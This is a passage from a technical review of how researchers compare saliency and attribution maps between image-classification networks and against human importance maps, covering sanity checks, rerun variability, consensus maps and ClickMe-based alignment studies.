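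Within the eight dog cells, the rank correlation is −0.52, and the two maps rank the background cells in exactly opposite orders. All of the agreement therefore comes from both maps ranking the dog above its surroundings. Real maps show milder versions of the same gap. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that Grad-CAM maps from retrained copies of DenseNet161 correlated at 0.78 on average, while the top 5% had an IoU of 0.41.

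IoU is low when two regions differ greatly in size. The smallest sufficient sets that Kelly and colleagues found covered between 5% and 25% of the picture on average, depending on the network. A 5% set entirely inside a 25% set would have an IoU of only 0.20. They used the related Dice score, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas and would give 0.33. Both scores are 0 for any two sets that don't overlap, so Kelly and colleagues also measured the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any pixel in one set to the nearest pixel in the other. This distinguishes sets that are close together from sets that are far apart.

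Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, pair IoU with the pointing game, which only checks whether the single most important pixel falls inside the human region. They added a coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits and trained two networks. The first saw random colours, so it had to use the digit, while the second saw colours that identified the digit. When the colours matched the digits, the networks were right on 98.1% and 99.6% of pictures respectively, so accuracy did not reveal the difference. The most important pixel in a gradient map fell on the digit in 69.9% of pictures for the first network and 4.8% for the second. The IoU with the digit was 0.29 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The first network's IoU was low even though it used the digit, because IoU penalises a map for marking only part of an object.

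### Agreement that comes from the method

A coarse method can make two maps look more alike than a fine one would. Suppose two maps share a broad pattern, and each also has independent pixel-level noise with nine times the pattern's variance. Pixel by pixel, they correlate at 0.10. Averaging each map over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels removes most of the noise and raises the correlation to 0.84. This may partly explain why Re Depaolini and Hasson found moderate correlations between different networks' Grad-CAM maps but mostly near-zero ones between their masking maps.

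Coarse maps are also more likely to agree by chance. A 7 by 7 map has only 49 values, however many pixels it covers after enlargement. If those values were independent, about one in three pairs of unrelated maps would have a correlation above 0.14 or below -0.14. Neighbouring cells usually have similar values, which makes chance correlations even larger.

LIME can make two networks' maps agree more because its superpixels depend only on the photograph. If both maps use the same superpixels, they are built from the same patches regardless of what the networks compute.

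### Sanity checks with random weights

A method could also produce similar maps for two networks because its output hardly depends on the networks. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018. They took trained networks, including one trained on ImageNet, and replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map reflects what the network learned, this should change it. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

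Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the object's edges.

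For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers scored the maps. Maps that multiply slopes by pixel values still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept them.

Later work supports the idea that a map should depend on the weights, but has made the test less useful for ranking methods. Yona and Greenfeld (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021) ran the test on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed.

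*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) identified two deeper problems. Maps of pure noise get the best scores because they never resemble one another, so the test favours speckled gradient maps. An accurate map also shouldn't change completely, because part of the network's behaviour survives the randomisation. In a ResNet, for example, skip connections carry signals past the randomised layers, and the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. When the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients at finding the ones that mattered to the network. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the weights affects the map at all.

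Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, to reduce the advantage of speckle. Gradient maps did worse on this version, but the largest gap in similarity scores between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for another. The other repair randomises every layer and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, using the entropy $\xi$ of its values:

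$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map after randomising. A positive $q$ means that the map has become more disordered, as it should. None of the ten methods they compared came out best across all networks and image sets.

Whether two maps appear to agree can depend on the score. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studied small medical images, maps from a trained and a randomised network had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the top 10% of the two maps shared only 0.109 of their area, about what chance would give. The cosine was high because smooth maps with no negative values all point in roughly the same direction. The method in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the internal routes by which networks pass importance back to the pixels, and can distinguish a trained network from a randomised one even when their maps look alike. Similar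 maps therefore don't establish that two networks compute their answers in the same way.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still rank the regions badly. Researchers test the ranking by deletion, removing the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring how fast the network's performance falls, or by insertion, restoring those pixels first to an empty picture. Nielsen and colleagues found that the two tests often give conflicting results about which maps are good. In the medical study, Grad-CAM did better than a map of random numbers on deletion (0.341 against 0.376, where lower is better) but worse on insertion (0.364 against 0.376, where higher is better). Nielsen and colleagues proposed adding a faint copy of the map to the picture instead of removing pixels. Plain gradients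 did best on that test, which is unsurprising because it changes pixels slightly and gradients measure the effect of small changes.

### A procedure for comparing maps

1. Use at least two methods that answer different questions, and match one of them to the human data where possible. Maps from erasing objects correspond to masking, and recognition from fragments corresponds to the smallest sufficient set.
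2. For LIME, report $R^2$ for every picture and set a minimum fit before looking at the results.
3. Average the finer map down to the coarser map's grid. Enlarging the coarse map adds no information.
4. Report a rank correlation and the overlap of the top few per cent, each with its chance level. If an outline of the object is available, also compute the correlation inside it.
5. Give one network random weights in every layer and score its maps against the other network's, or against people's. Any agreement above the chance level that remains comes from the method, the photographs or the network's design, and not from what the network learned.

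## Testing whether comparable networks rely on the same regions

Two networks can be equally accurate and still base their answers on different parts of a picture. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) point out that the name covers several things: many networks may come close to the best accuracy, those networks may label particular pictures differently, and networks that give the same label may do so on different evidence. Attribution maps are relevant to the last of these, so the paper compares two networks' maps only on pictures that both label alike.

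Reruns give the baseline for judging any gap between architectures, so they come first.

### Reruns of one architecture

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the order of the training pictures or the dropout setting (the share of units that training switches off at random). Some networks read handwritten digits, and others detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. They made most of their maps with SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution by hiding pixels in many combinations. They made others with integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one.

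They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two runs a map came from. If it is right on a share $M$ of the maps, the consistency of the explanations, averaged over pairs of runs, is

$$C = 1 - \text{average of } 2\,\lvert M-0.5\rvert$$

A consistency of 1 means that the classifier does no better than a coin toss, and 0 means that it always identifies the run. Reruns of DenseNet-121 on the X-rays scored 0.33 with SHAP, meaning the classifier was right about 83% of the time, and 0.17 with integrated gradients. Reruns of ResNet-18 on the digits scored 0. Support vector machines, an older kind of model whose training has a single best solution, scored 0.94.

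These low scores show that reruns leave a recognisable mark on the maps, but not that the networks use different regions. Watson and colleagues chose the measure because it picks up small differences that ordinary similarity scores miss. However, it doesn't show whether a difference is small or large. Suppose two runs' maps were identical except for one corner pixel, always 0.01 in one run and 0.02 in the other. The maps would correlate almost perfectly, yet the classifier would identify the run every time and the consistency would be 0. The paper's sample X-rays are better evidence that the networks use different regions, because the maps differed over the lungs and heart as well as in the background, but the paper shows only three X-rays.

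Apicella and his co-authors repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights in one pool, only the order of the data in another and only the dropout in a third. For pictures, they used a small residual network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of clothing photographs. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer networks close to the best accuracy than the other two changes did, but those networks disagreed more about individual pictures. So a large number of good networks doesn't mean that they differ much. Maps from four attribution methods showed that networks with similar accuracy could rely on different features. The source of randomness made less difference on pictures.

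Transformers can vary even more. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) classifies vision transformers by whether their explanations are aligned, inverted or unexplainable. The mixture of training data made one pattern more likely than the others but did not determine which one a network would show. In one configuration, three networks trained on the same data from different seeds each showed a different pattern. A researcher who had trained only one of them could easily have mistaken its pattern for a property of the architecture.

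### Reruns against a change of architecture

In an early study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained two copies of InceptionV3 and one DenseNet121, both convolutional designs, to detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They made saliency maps with eight methods and used the structural similarity index to compare maps between the two copies and between the two designs. The index combines brightness, contrast and local structure, and runs from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical images.

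On the pneumonia X-rays, every method gave more similar maps for the two copies of InceptionV3 than for InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. SmoothGrad scored lowest, at 0.27 for the copies and 0.18 for the different architectures. XRAI, which marks out regions of the picture and then adds up the pixel scores in each, scored highest, at 0.84 and 0.75. On the collapsed-lung X-rays, XRAI's scores fell to 0.64 and 0.49. There, SmoothGrad and a related method gave more similar maps for the two architectures than for the two copies, which suggests that noise accounted for much of the difference in both comparisons.

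These reruns were also not fully independent, because the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, yet their maps still differed. For comparison, the researchers trained pairs of networks to mark the diseased area directly. Each pair scored 0.98 on the collapsed lungs and 0.80 on pneumonia. The 0.98 probably overstates the agreement, since most of the area in such an output is blank, but the result still shows that separately trained networks can produce repeatable maps when they are trained to mark a specific area.

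XRAI's high scores are weak evidence that the networks agreed. In the random-weights check, XRAI maps still resembled the original ones more than maps of two different X-rays resembled each other. XRAI also marks out the same regions in a picture for both networks, just as LIME uses the same patches. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed the random-weights check, although guided backpropagation had failed a similar test that Adebayo and colleagues ran on ordinary photographs.

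The choice of score also changed which method looked most stable. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), a report by the same team from a few months earlier, compared the same two architectures on the pneumonia X-rays using rank correlation, and Grad-CAM had the highest agreement between them.

### Six pretrained networks with ten heads each

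Re Depaolini and Hasson made the most detailed comparison across architectures, using the methods described earlier for making maps and measuring human reliability. Their networks predicted how authentic AI-generated pictures seemed to people. The researchers started with 2,400 pictures from six image generators and dropped those whose prompts asked for something unrealistic, such as an illustration, which left 1,367.

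The researchers used six pretrained networks: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins is a ResNet trained on unlabelled pictures, while the others were trained on labelled ones. The researchers froze each network's weights and added a small trainable network, called a regression head, to turn its representation into a predicted rating. They trained ten heads per network, each from a different random start and on a different random 70% of the pictures, which gave 60 variants.

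To measure stability within an architecture, they compared its ten variants in all 45 pairs. For each picture, they correlated the two variants' maps and measured the overlap (IoU) between the most important 5% of each map.

| Network | Correlation with human ratings | Grad-CAM: map correlation | Grad-CAM: overlap of top 5% | LIME: map correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
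| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The correlations of 0.99 are much less impressive than they look, because freezing a network fixes the grids that Grad-CAM adds up, so the ten variants could differ only in the weights in the sum. The table shows that separately trained heads ended up with nearly the same weights in four of the networks. It doesn't show whether ResNet152 would develop the same grids if retrained from scratch, and the ten reruns by Mehrer and colleagues, whose last layers differed so much, are a reason to doubt it. The 0.78 for DenseNet161 is the surprising figure, since its variants had so little room to differ.

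Stable maps did not indicate good predictions. ResNet152 had some of the most stable maps and the largest prediction errors of the six networks. The networks also did not predict more accurately on the pictures where their variants agreed most. For Barlow Twins and EfficientNetB3, the variants agreed somewhat more on pictures that people rated as more authentic (correlations of 0.31 and 0.25), so stability depended partly on the picture's content.

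To compare architectures, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each network and correlated the averages for all 15 pairs of networks. With Grad-CAM, the correlations were moderate among DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3, ResNet152 and Barlow Twins, and much lower than those within each architecture. The two VGG networks, which had mostly tracked image quality, produced different maps from the other four. Agreement also varied greatly between pictures, with the networks' maps nearly coinciding on some and having little in common on others. With LIME, the correlations were low. With pixel masking, they were near zero on average, apart from 0.35 between the two VGG networks, although a few pictures exceeded 0.5.

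The near-zero correlation between masking maps is the most dramatic result but probably the least informative. Masking took so long that the researchers used one variant per network instead of averaging ten, and they never measured how well the masking maps of two variants of the same network agree. If those maps also correlate near zero, the method is noisy at the level of single pixels. A few pictures had correlations above 0.5, which suggests the maps aren't only noise, but we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the networks.

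LIME gives better evidence that the networks differ. Agreement between architectures was low, even though LIME's maps were reproducible, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 between variants, and all six networks shared the same patches, which should have made their maps more similar. LIME's mediocre fit weakens this evidence, because its formula may have missed different things in different networks.

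Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 predicted the human ratings about equally well, at 0.62 and 0.63, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one network's maps to the other's. Averaging the predictions of all 60 variants raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best architecture in that part of the study. The networks may have improved the average by picking up partly different information, although averaging also removes random error.

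### Convolutional networks and transformers

All six of those networks were convolutional. When a comparison includes transformers, two maps can differ because the method suits one network and not the other. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks, one convolutional and seven transformers of various designs. The methods that did best on the convolutional network were often not the best on the transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored well at locating the object on the convolutional network and most of the transformers, but poorly on the transformers that used linear attention, which needs less computation. Scoring against exact outlines instead of rectangles showed that the rectangle test was too easy and accounted for much of their apparent success.

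Some methods don't work on every network. Attention rollout traces how a transformer's patches draw on one another from layer to layer, so it can't be used on convolutional networks, and it applied to only one of the seven transformers. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, therefore chose methods to fit each family. They used Grad-CAM and two related methods for convolutional networks. For transformers and Vision Mamba (a newer design that processes the patches as a sequence), they used versions of relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers to the pixels. Convolutional networks tended to have diffuse maps, and transformers tended to have maps concentrated on small details. But Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes its maps diffuse regardless of the network, so this design alone can't show how much of the contrast comes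 from the networks.

Kelly and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same method for every network, one that needs only the network's inputs and outputs. The method searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network's answer unchanged. They compared 15 networks, three from each of five families, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Two families, ViT and EVA, were transformers, and the other three (Inception, ResNet and ConvNext) were convolutional.

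The Inception networks needed 23% to 25% of the picture on average, the ResNets 13% to 14%, the ViTs 10% to 16%, and the EVA and ConvNext networks only 5% to 8%. Networks within each family except Inception also differed by more than chance would explain. Accuracy can't fully explain these differences. ViT Large, the most accurate of the 15 on the 500 labelled pictures (90.0%), needed 9.9% of the picture, while EVA Giant, with 89.4% accuracy, needed 5.4%.

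A smaller set doesn't necessarily mean that a network normally uses less of the picture. The method blanks out everything outside the set, which produces images unlike those in ordinary training, and a network that is robust to unusual images will give the same answer with more of the picture blanked out. Kelly and colleagues treat the size of the set as a sign of this robustness, and also suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting. The EVA and ConvNext networks were trained on larger collections, which could plausibly have made them more robust to blank surroundings.

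To compare where the sets lie, the researchers took the most accurate network from each family and measured overlap with the Dice score on pictures that all five classified correctly. The scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, which they describe as low. What counts as low depends on the sizes of the sets, so the last two columns below give the scores for random placement and for complete nesting, roughly calculated from the average sizes.

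| Pair | Dice score | If placed at random | If one lay inside the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext and ViT Large | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| EVA Giant and ConvNext | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| ResNet152 and Inception V4 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| EVA Giant and Inception V4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The first three pairs have nearly the same Dice score, but EVA Giant and ConvNext overlap about five times as much as they would with random placement, while ResNet152 and Inception V4 overlap less than twice as much. The networks share some pixels, but all of them remain far from the best possible score. The random figures are for sets of pixels placed anywhere in the frame. Sets that keep to the main object would overlap more by chance, so the agreement is weaker than it appears in the table.

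For a photograph of a seashell, the set for ResNet152 lay in a different area from the other networks' sets, which clustered around the upper part of the shell. ResNet152 might also have recognised the shell from its upper part, just as the invented network accepted either a dog's head or its tail. The study doesn't test whether one network's set is enough for another, which would settle this directly.

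Networks can also rely on the same region and reach different answers. For a picture labelled "home theater", a ConvNext network and an EVA network had sets of similar size and position, but ConvNext classified the picture as "television" and EVA as "home theater". Networks can also rely on the same region and make the same mistake. The five best networks all classified a grey fox as a hyena, with sets around the middle and rear of its body. None of the sets included the black-striped tail that helps people identify the animal.

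### A committee of eighty networks

The comparisons so far take networks two at a time. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, looked for what a large group has in common. They used 81 networks trained on ImageNet and 85 that they had retrained to identify bird species, and proceeded in three steps:

1. Make an attribution map of the picture for every network, with LIME or SmoothGrad.
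2. Combine the maps into a consensus map. For SmoothGrad, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and take the average. For LIME, where $L_{ik}$ is the importance of patch $k$ to network $i$ and $m$ is the number of networks, the consensus value of the patch is

$$c_k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L_{ik}^2}{\lVert L_i\rVert}$$

3. Score each network by how similar its own map is to the consensus, and average over all the pictures.

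Squaring in the LIME formula removes the minus signs, so a patch that counts strongly against the label adds as much to the consensus as one that supports it equally strongly.

Networks closer to the consensus tended to be more accurate. On ImageNet the correlation was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad, and on the birds it was 0.91 and 0.88. In smaller groups of about 20 networks trained on cars, flowers or food, it was between 0.88 and 0.95. This seems to support the idea that good networks converge on the same evidence, similar to what Huh and colleagues proposed for representations.

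But the ImageNet correlation depends heavily on the weakest networks. AlexNet, with an accuracy of 57.5%, had a LIME consensus score of 0.59, and several small networks designed for phones were also low on both measures. Among networks above 75% accuracy, the paper's figures show almost no relationship. DenseNet121, at 75.5%, scored 0.86, while SENet154, at 80.3%, scored 0.81. Li and colleagues also found no positive correlation among the 16 ResNets, where an 18-layer network was closer to the consensus than a more accurate one with 200 layers. The result seems to separate poor networks from good ones, but it gives little help in deciding which of two good networks uses better evidence, and little support for the idea that the best networks are the most alike.

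The test is also partly circular, because each network contributes to the consensus it is judged against. The effect is small with so many networks. If 81 maps had nothing in common and the consensus were their plain average, each map would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with it. With 15 maps, the similarity would be 0.26.

A bigger problem is that the ImageNet committee included the 16 ResNets and a number of close variants, so each ResNet was scored partly against networks built like it. To test whether changing the committee changed the scores, the researchers formed 20 committees, each containing the 16 ResNets and 10 to 20 other networks. The ResNets' scores correlated at 0.96 on average with the original ones. But the ResNets held between 44% and 62% of the votes in each committee, so this shows only that the choice of the other members made little difference to how the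 ResNets compared with one another. A fairer test would compare each network with a consensus that leaves out its whole family.

The bird photographs came with outlines that did not depend on the committee, and Li and colleagues scored the maps against them by average precision. The consensus map matched the outlines better than any single network's map, and a committee of about 15 networks did nearly as well as all 85. One would expect this if every map contained a common signal and its own errors, since averaging keeps the signal and cancels errors that differ from network to network.

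The maps may agree only on where the bird is. Networks whose maps matched the outlines well were nearly always close to the consensus too, with correlations of 0.89 for LIME and 0.91 for SmoothGrad. The consensus score on these pictures may therefore mostly measure how well a map separates the bird from the background. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets contain one main object per picture, and in a photograph with several objects the consensus didn't always match the outlines.

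An outline also doesn't show which part of the bird matters, so the consensus could match it perfectly even if the networks relied on the wing and people on the beak. The researchers collected no maps of the regions people use, but they did show people the explanations from pairs of networks and ask which better revealed how the network had reached its answer. The five networks in this test ranked in the same order as their consensus scores, but they ranged from AlexNet to DenseNet161, so the order could reflect their general quality. People choosing between two explanations are also judging which is more convincing, and a map that falls neatly on the bird may convince them even if they would have used a different part.

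The consensus can also hide disagreement, as the average human map did when some people marked a dog's head and others its tail. If 60 networks identify a bird by its head and 20 by its tail, the 20 get low scores no matter how accurate they are. Reporting how well the individual maps match one another, along with the consensus, would reveal the split.

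## Testing whether networks rely on the regions people choose

Testing whether networks and people use the same part of a bird requires human importance maps, not just outlines. ClickMe, the game in which players painted the parts of a photograph that would help a network name it, supplied enough of these maps for a large comparison.

### Eighty-four networks against the ClickMe maps

In 2022 Fel and colleagues scored 84 networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks, transformers, networks trained on unlabelled pictures, and adversarially trained networks, which are trained on pictures with tiny changes chosen to fool them. For each photograph, they computed the rank correlation between the network's plain gradient map and the average ClickMe map. They averaged these correlations over photographs and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from two halves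 of the players. They chose plain gradients because the method runs on any network and has no settings to adjust.

DenseNet121 came closest to people, at 38%. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.8%, but scored only 22%, the same as BagNet33, a deliberately limited network that uses only small patches and gets 63% of ImageNet right. People had mostly marked animals' faces and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings.

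Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all the ClickMe maps, using it as the map for every photograph. This average is brightest near the middle because people tend to center what they photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher.

Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment with people fell as accuracy rose, which the paper calls a trade-off. It illustrates this with a Pareto frontier, the line through the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and alignment. This line slopes downwards even if the two scores are unrelated, because it leaves out any network that another beats on both. Every network more accurate than the best-aligned one must also have a lower alignment score. The frontier is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off, and the low alignment scores of so many of the most accurate networks are better evidence.

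The trade-off also appeared in two other sets of human data. One came from Clicktionary, the earlier game with two human players. The other came from a repeat of the rapid test in which people tell animals from other things using fragments of pictures, this time with 199 people and the pixels that Clicktionary players had picked. The networks were tested on the same pictures, and BagNet33 came closest to people in how quickly its accuracy rose as more of the picture appeared.

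This last test doesn't use attribution maps, which makes it a useful check on the other two. Plain gradients are speckled, which lowers their correlation with a smooth human map whatever the network relies on. If newer designs have rougher gradients, part of the decline in the map scores could come from the attribution method. But BagNet33 may have matched people on fragments partly because it adds up evidence from small patches, so it loses little when the rest of the picture is removed.

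Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the trade-off. The best networks may now be better than people at naming ImageNet pictures, and this could require different evidence from what people use. Or, since many ImageNet labels are wrong or debatable, the networks may have gained accuracy by exploiting shortcuts in the dataset. They consider the second explanation at least as likely.

### Adding human maps to the training

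The same paper tried to remove the trade-off by training networks on the human maps. The researchers call the method the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert z(P_i(g))^{+}-z(P_i(\phi))^{+}\big\rVert^{2}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map of the same photograph. $P_i$ produces increasingly blurry and small versions of each map, so the two maps must match in outline as well as in detail. $z$ rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only above-average values, so the penalty ignores the unimportant areas. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta_j$ small. Photographs without a ClickMe map counted only towards the label penalty.

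The team trained four networks this way. The vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 showed similar gains. EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. If alignment were measured against the noise ceiling of 0.89 instead of the split-half figure of 0.66, the transformer's would have risen from 21% to 54%.

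Some of this gain is expected, because the training reduces the difference between gradient maps and ClickMe maps, and the test measures nearly the same difference on new photographs. A network could learn to have large gradients in the regions people choose while still depending on the background. The animal test makes this less likely. The harmonised transformer was not trained to respond to fragments as people do, yet its accuracy rose with the visible share of the picture much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the picture.

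The gain in accuracy could also come from the rest of the training recipe. To check, the researchers trained ResNet50 and VGG16 with the same recipe but without human maps, and those networks only matched their published accuracy. For the transformer, which gained most in alignment, the recipe may still account for part of the 4% gain in accuracy.

### Larger networks move further away

The same group returned to the question with a larger and newer collection of networks in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). They took hundreds of networks, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, from a public library covering a decade of computer vision. To compare accuracy fairly, they used a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture and that five people had labelled over a year. On that version, 111 networks performed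 within the human range and four outperformed people.

This time the researchers used smoothed gradients. An adversarially trained, extra-wide ResNet-50 matched the ClickMe maps best, capturing about 50% of their variance. Alignment dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Linsley and his co-authors attribute the drop to features that people ignore, such as background textures, overall image statistics and even watermarks.

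Taken literally, the 50% means a correlation of about 0.71 with the human maps, while the best network in 2022 had a raw correlation of about 0.25, or 6% of the variance. The 2022 collection already contained adversarially trained networks, so better networks can't explain most of that jump. Smoothing probably explains a good deal of it. If the 50% is instead a correlation divided by human agreement, as in 2022, the raw correlation would be 0.33. Adversarial training also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in pixels, which is the sensitivity a gradient measures, so a tidier gradient map may account for some of this network's lead.

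The decline also appeared with smoothed gradients, so speckle alone is unlikely to have caused it. Linsley and colleagues then split the networks into those less accurate and those more accurate than the best-aligned network, and tested which design choices were related to alignment in each group. Alignment was related to the training data and training routine among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones. The researchers conclude that the methods behind recent gains in accuracy have little to do with how people see. A weaker interpretation is possible, because networks chosen for high accuracy resemble one another in many respects, which leaves less variation for any design choice to explain.

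Recordings from monkeys' brains gave similar results. In one experiment, researchers recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects, while monkeys fixated on different points of a photograph. This produced a map of which parts the neurons responded to. More accurate networks predicted these maps better up to a certain accuracy, and worse beyond it. Training networks on ClickMe maps significantly improved their predictions of the neurons' responses. This is probably the best evidence that the training changes more than a network's gradient maps, because it used no data from monkeys' neurons.

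### Varying only the objective

Recent networks differ from older ones in size, data, design and objective at once, so neither study can show which of these moved them away from people. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept everything fixed except the objective. Ordinary classifiers have a discriminative objective, meaning that they learn the probability of a label $y$ given a picture $x$. A generative objective rewards a network for learning which pictures are probable at all. The two add up to the probability of the picture and label together:

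$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

One network can learn both to classify pictures and to model their probability, using the same class scores $s_k$. The softmax turns the scores into label probabilities. Dividing the sum $\sum_k e^{s_k}$ by a constant, which researchers have to approximate by sampling, gives the probability of the picture. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the generative part, after rescaling so that neither part dominates by accident. The team trained 11 versions, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran each twice.

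The gradient maps matched the ClickMe maps best at $\alpha=0.3$. At $\alpha=0$ the maps were diffuse and broken up. They tightened around the object as $\alpha$ rose to 0.3 and became less focused above that. In five other comparisons with people, including judgements of gloss and the errors people make on distorted pictures, the best mixture had $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.8.

Chang Ortega and his co-authors stress that neither extreme came out best in any of the six comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the mixture made no difference and the winner among the 11 versions were random, a middle version would still win all six about 30% of the time. The purely generative network had also never learned to name categories, so it was unlikely to win some of the tests. The gradual change in the maps is better evidence for a real optimum, though it rests on two runs per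 setting. The networks worked on a compressed version of each picture, so the researchers had to trace the maps back to pixels through the program that undoes the compression. All 11 versions shared that program, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those of the 84 networks.

### Six human tasks and a more positive result

Langlois and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion in 2021. They ran 79 experiments with 7,810 participants and found significant overlap between the regions that matter to people and those that matter to networks. Of the participants, 4,050 helped make the human maps, and most of the others took a recognition test.

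The six kinds of human map, made for the same 25 images, differed considerably, so the researchers used principal component analysis to extract what they had in common. This method finds the weighted combination of several measurements that captures the most shared variation. The combined map's correlations with the six ranged from 0.42 to 0.81. The researchers compared the combined map with maps made by applying several attribution methods to each of several networks, including AlexNet, ResNet and a vision transformer.

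The best match, a correlation of 0.71, came from AlexNet with a combination of SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. The same maps correlated less well with the individual human tasks, at 0.36 to 0.65. Some other combinations of network and method scored about 0. The choice of attribution method explained 35.9% of the variation in the scores, the architecture 25.3% and the training pictures only 1.5%. Maps based on guided backpropagation averaged 0.51, compared with 0.27 for Grad-CAM and its relatives.

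The maps from guided backpropagation best predicted people, but they hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers. These maps may therefore depend little on what the network learned. Langlois and his co-authors also found that the networks' maps predicted people about as well as older programs, built without deep learning, that estimate where people will look.

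### Why the two studies emphasise different things

A correlation of 0.25 between a network's maps and people's, measured over many photographs, can be far above zero and still far below the agreement between people. Langlois and his co-authors asked whether there was any overlap and reported how far the correlations were from zero, while Fel and his co-authors asked how human-like networks had become and reported how far they were from the agreement between people. In both studies, most networks were far above zero and far below the agreement between people.

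The raw scores also differ, for several reasons. Langlois et al. blurred each network's maps by whatever amount best matched the human maps. They confirmed on held-out images, where the best score was 0.72, that this tuning had not inflated the scores. Fel et al. used unblurred gradients. Langlois et al. averaged the human maps over six tasks, which removes both chance variation and whatever is peculiar to one task, while Fel et al. used ClickMe, a single task. Langlois et al.'s 0.71 is also the best of many combinations of network and method. The average for the Grad-CAM family, 0.27, is much closer to the 0.25 of the best network in the 2022 study, although the two studies use different kinds of correlation.

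The most advanced networks did not produce the most human-like maps in either study. AlexNet, from 2012, did so in one and DenseNet121 in the other. The studies differ more in what they compare the networks with than in what they find about them. Langlois and his co-authors had only 25 images, too few to show a trend across dozens of networks.

### Masking pictures with each other's maps

Langlois and colleagues also tested, in both directions, whether the shared regions help with recognition. In one direction, they used networks' maps to darken greyscale versions of the photographs everywhere except where the map was bright. 3,600 people saw the masked pictures for 200 milliseconds each and picked the words that described them best. Some pictures had a mask made from their own map, and others had a mask made for a different picture.

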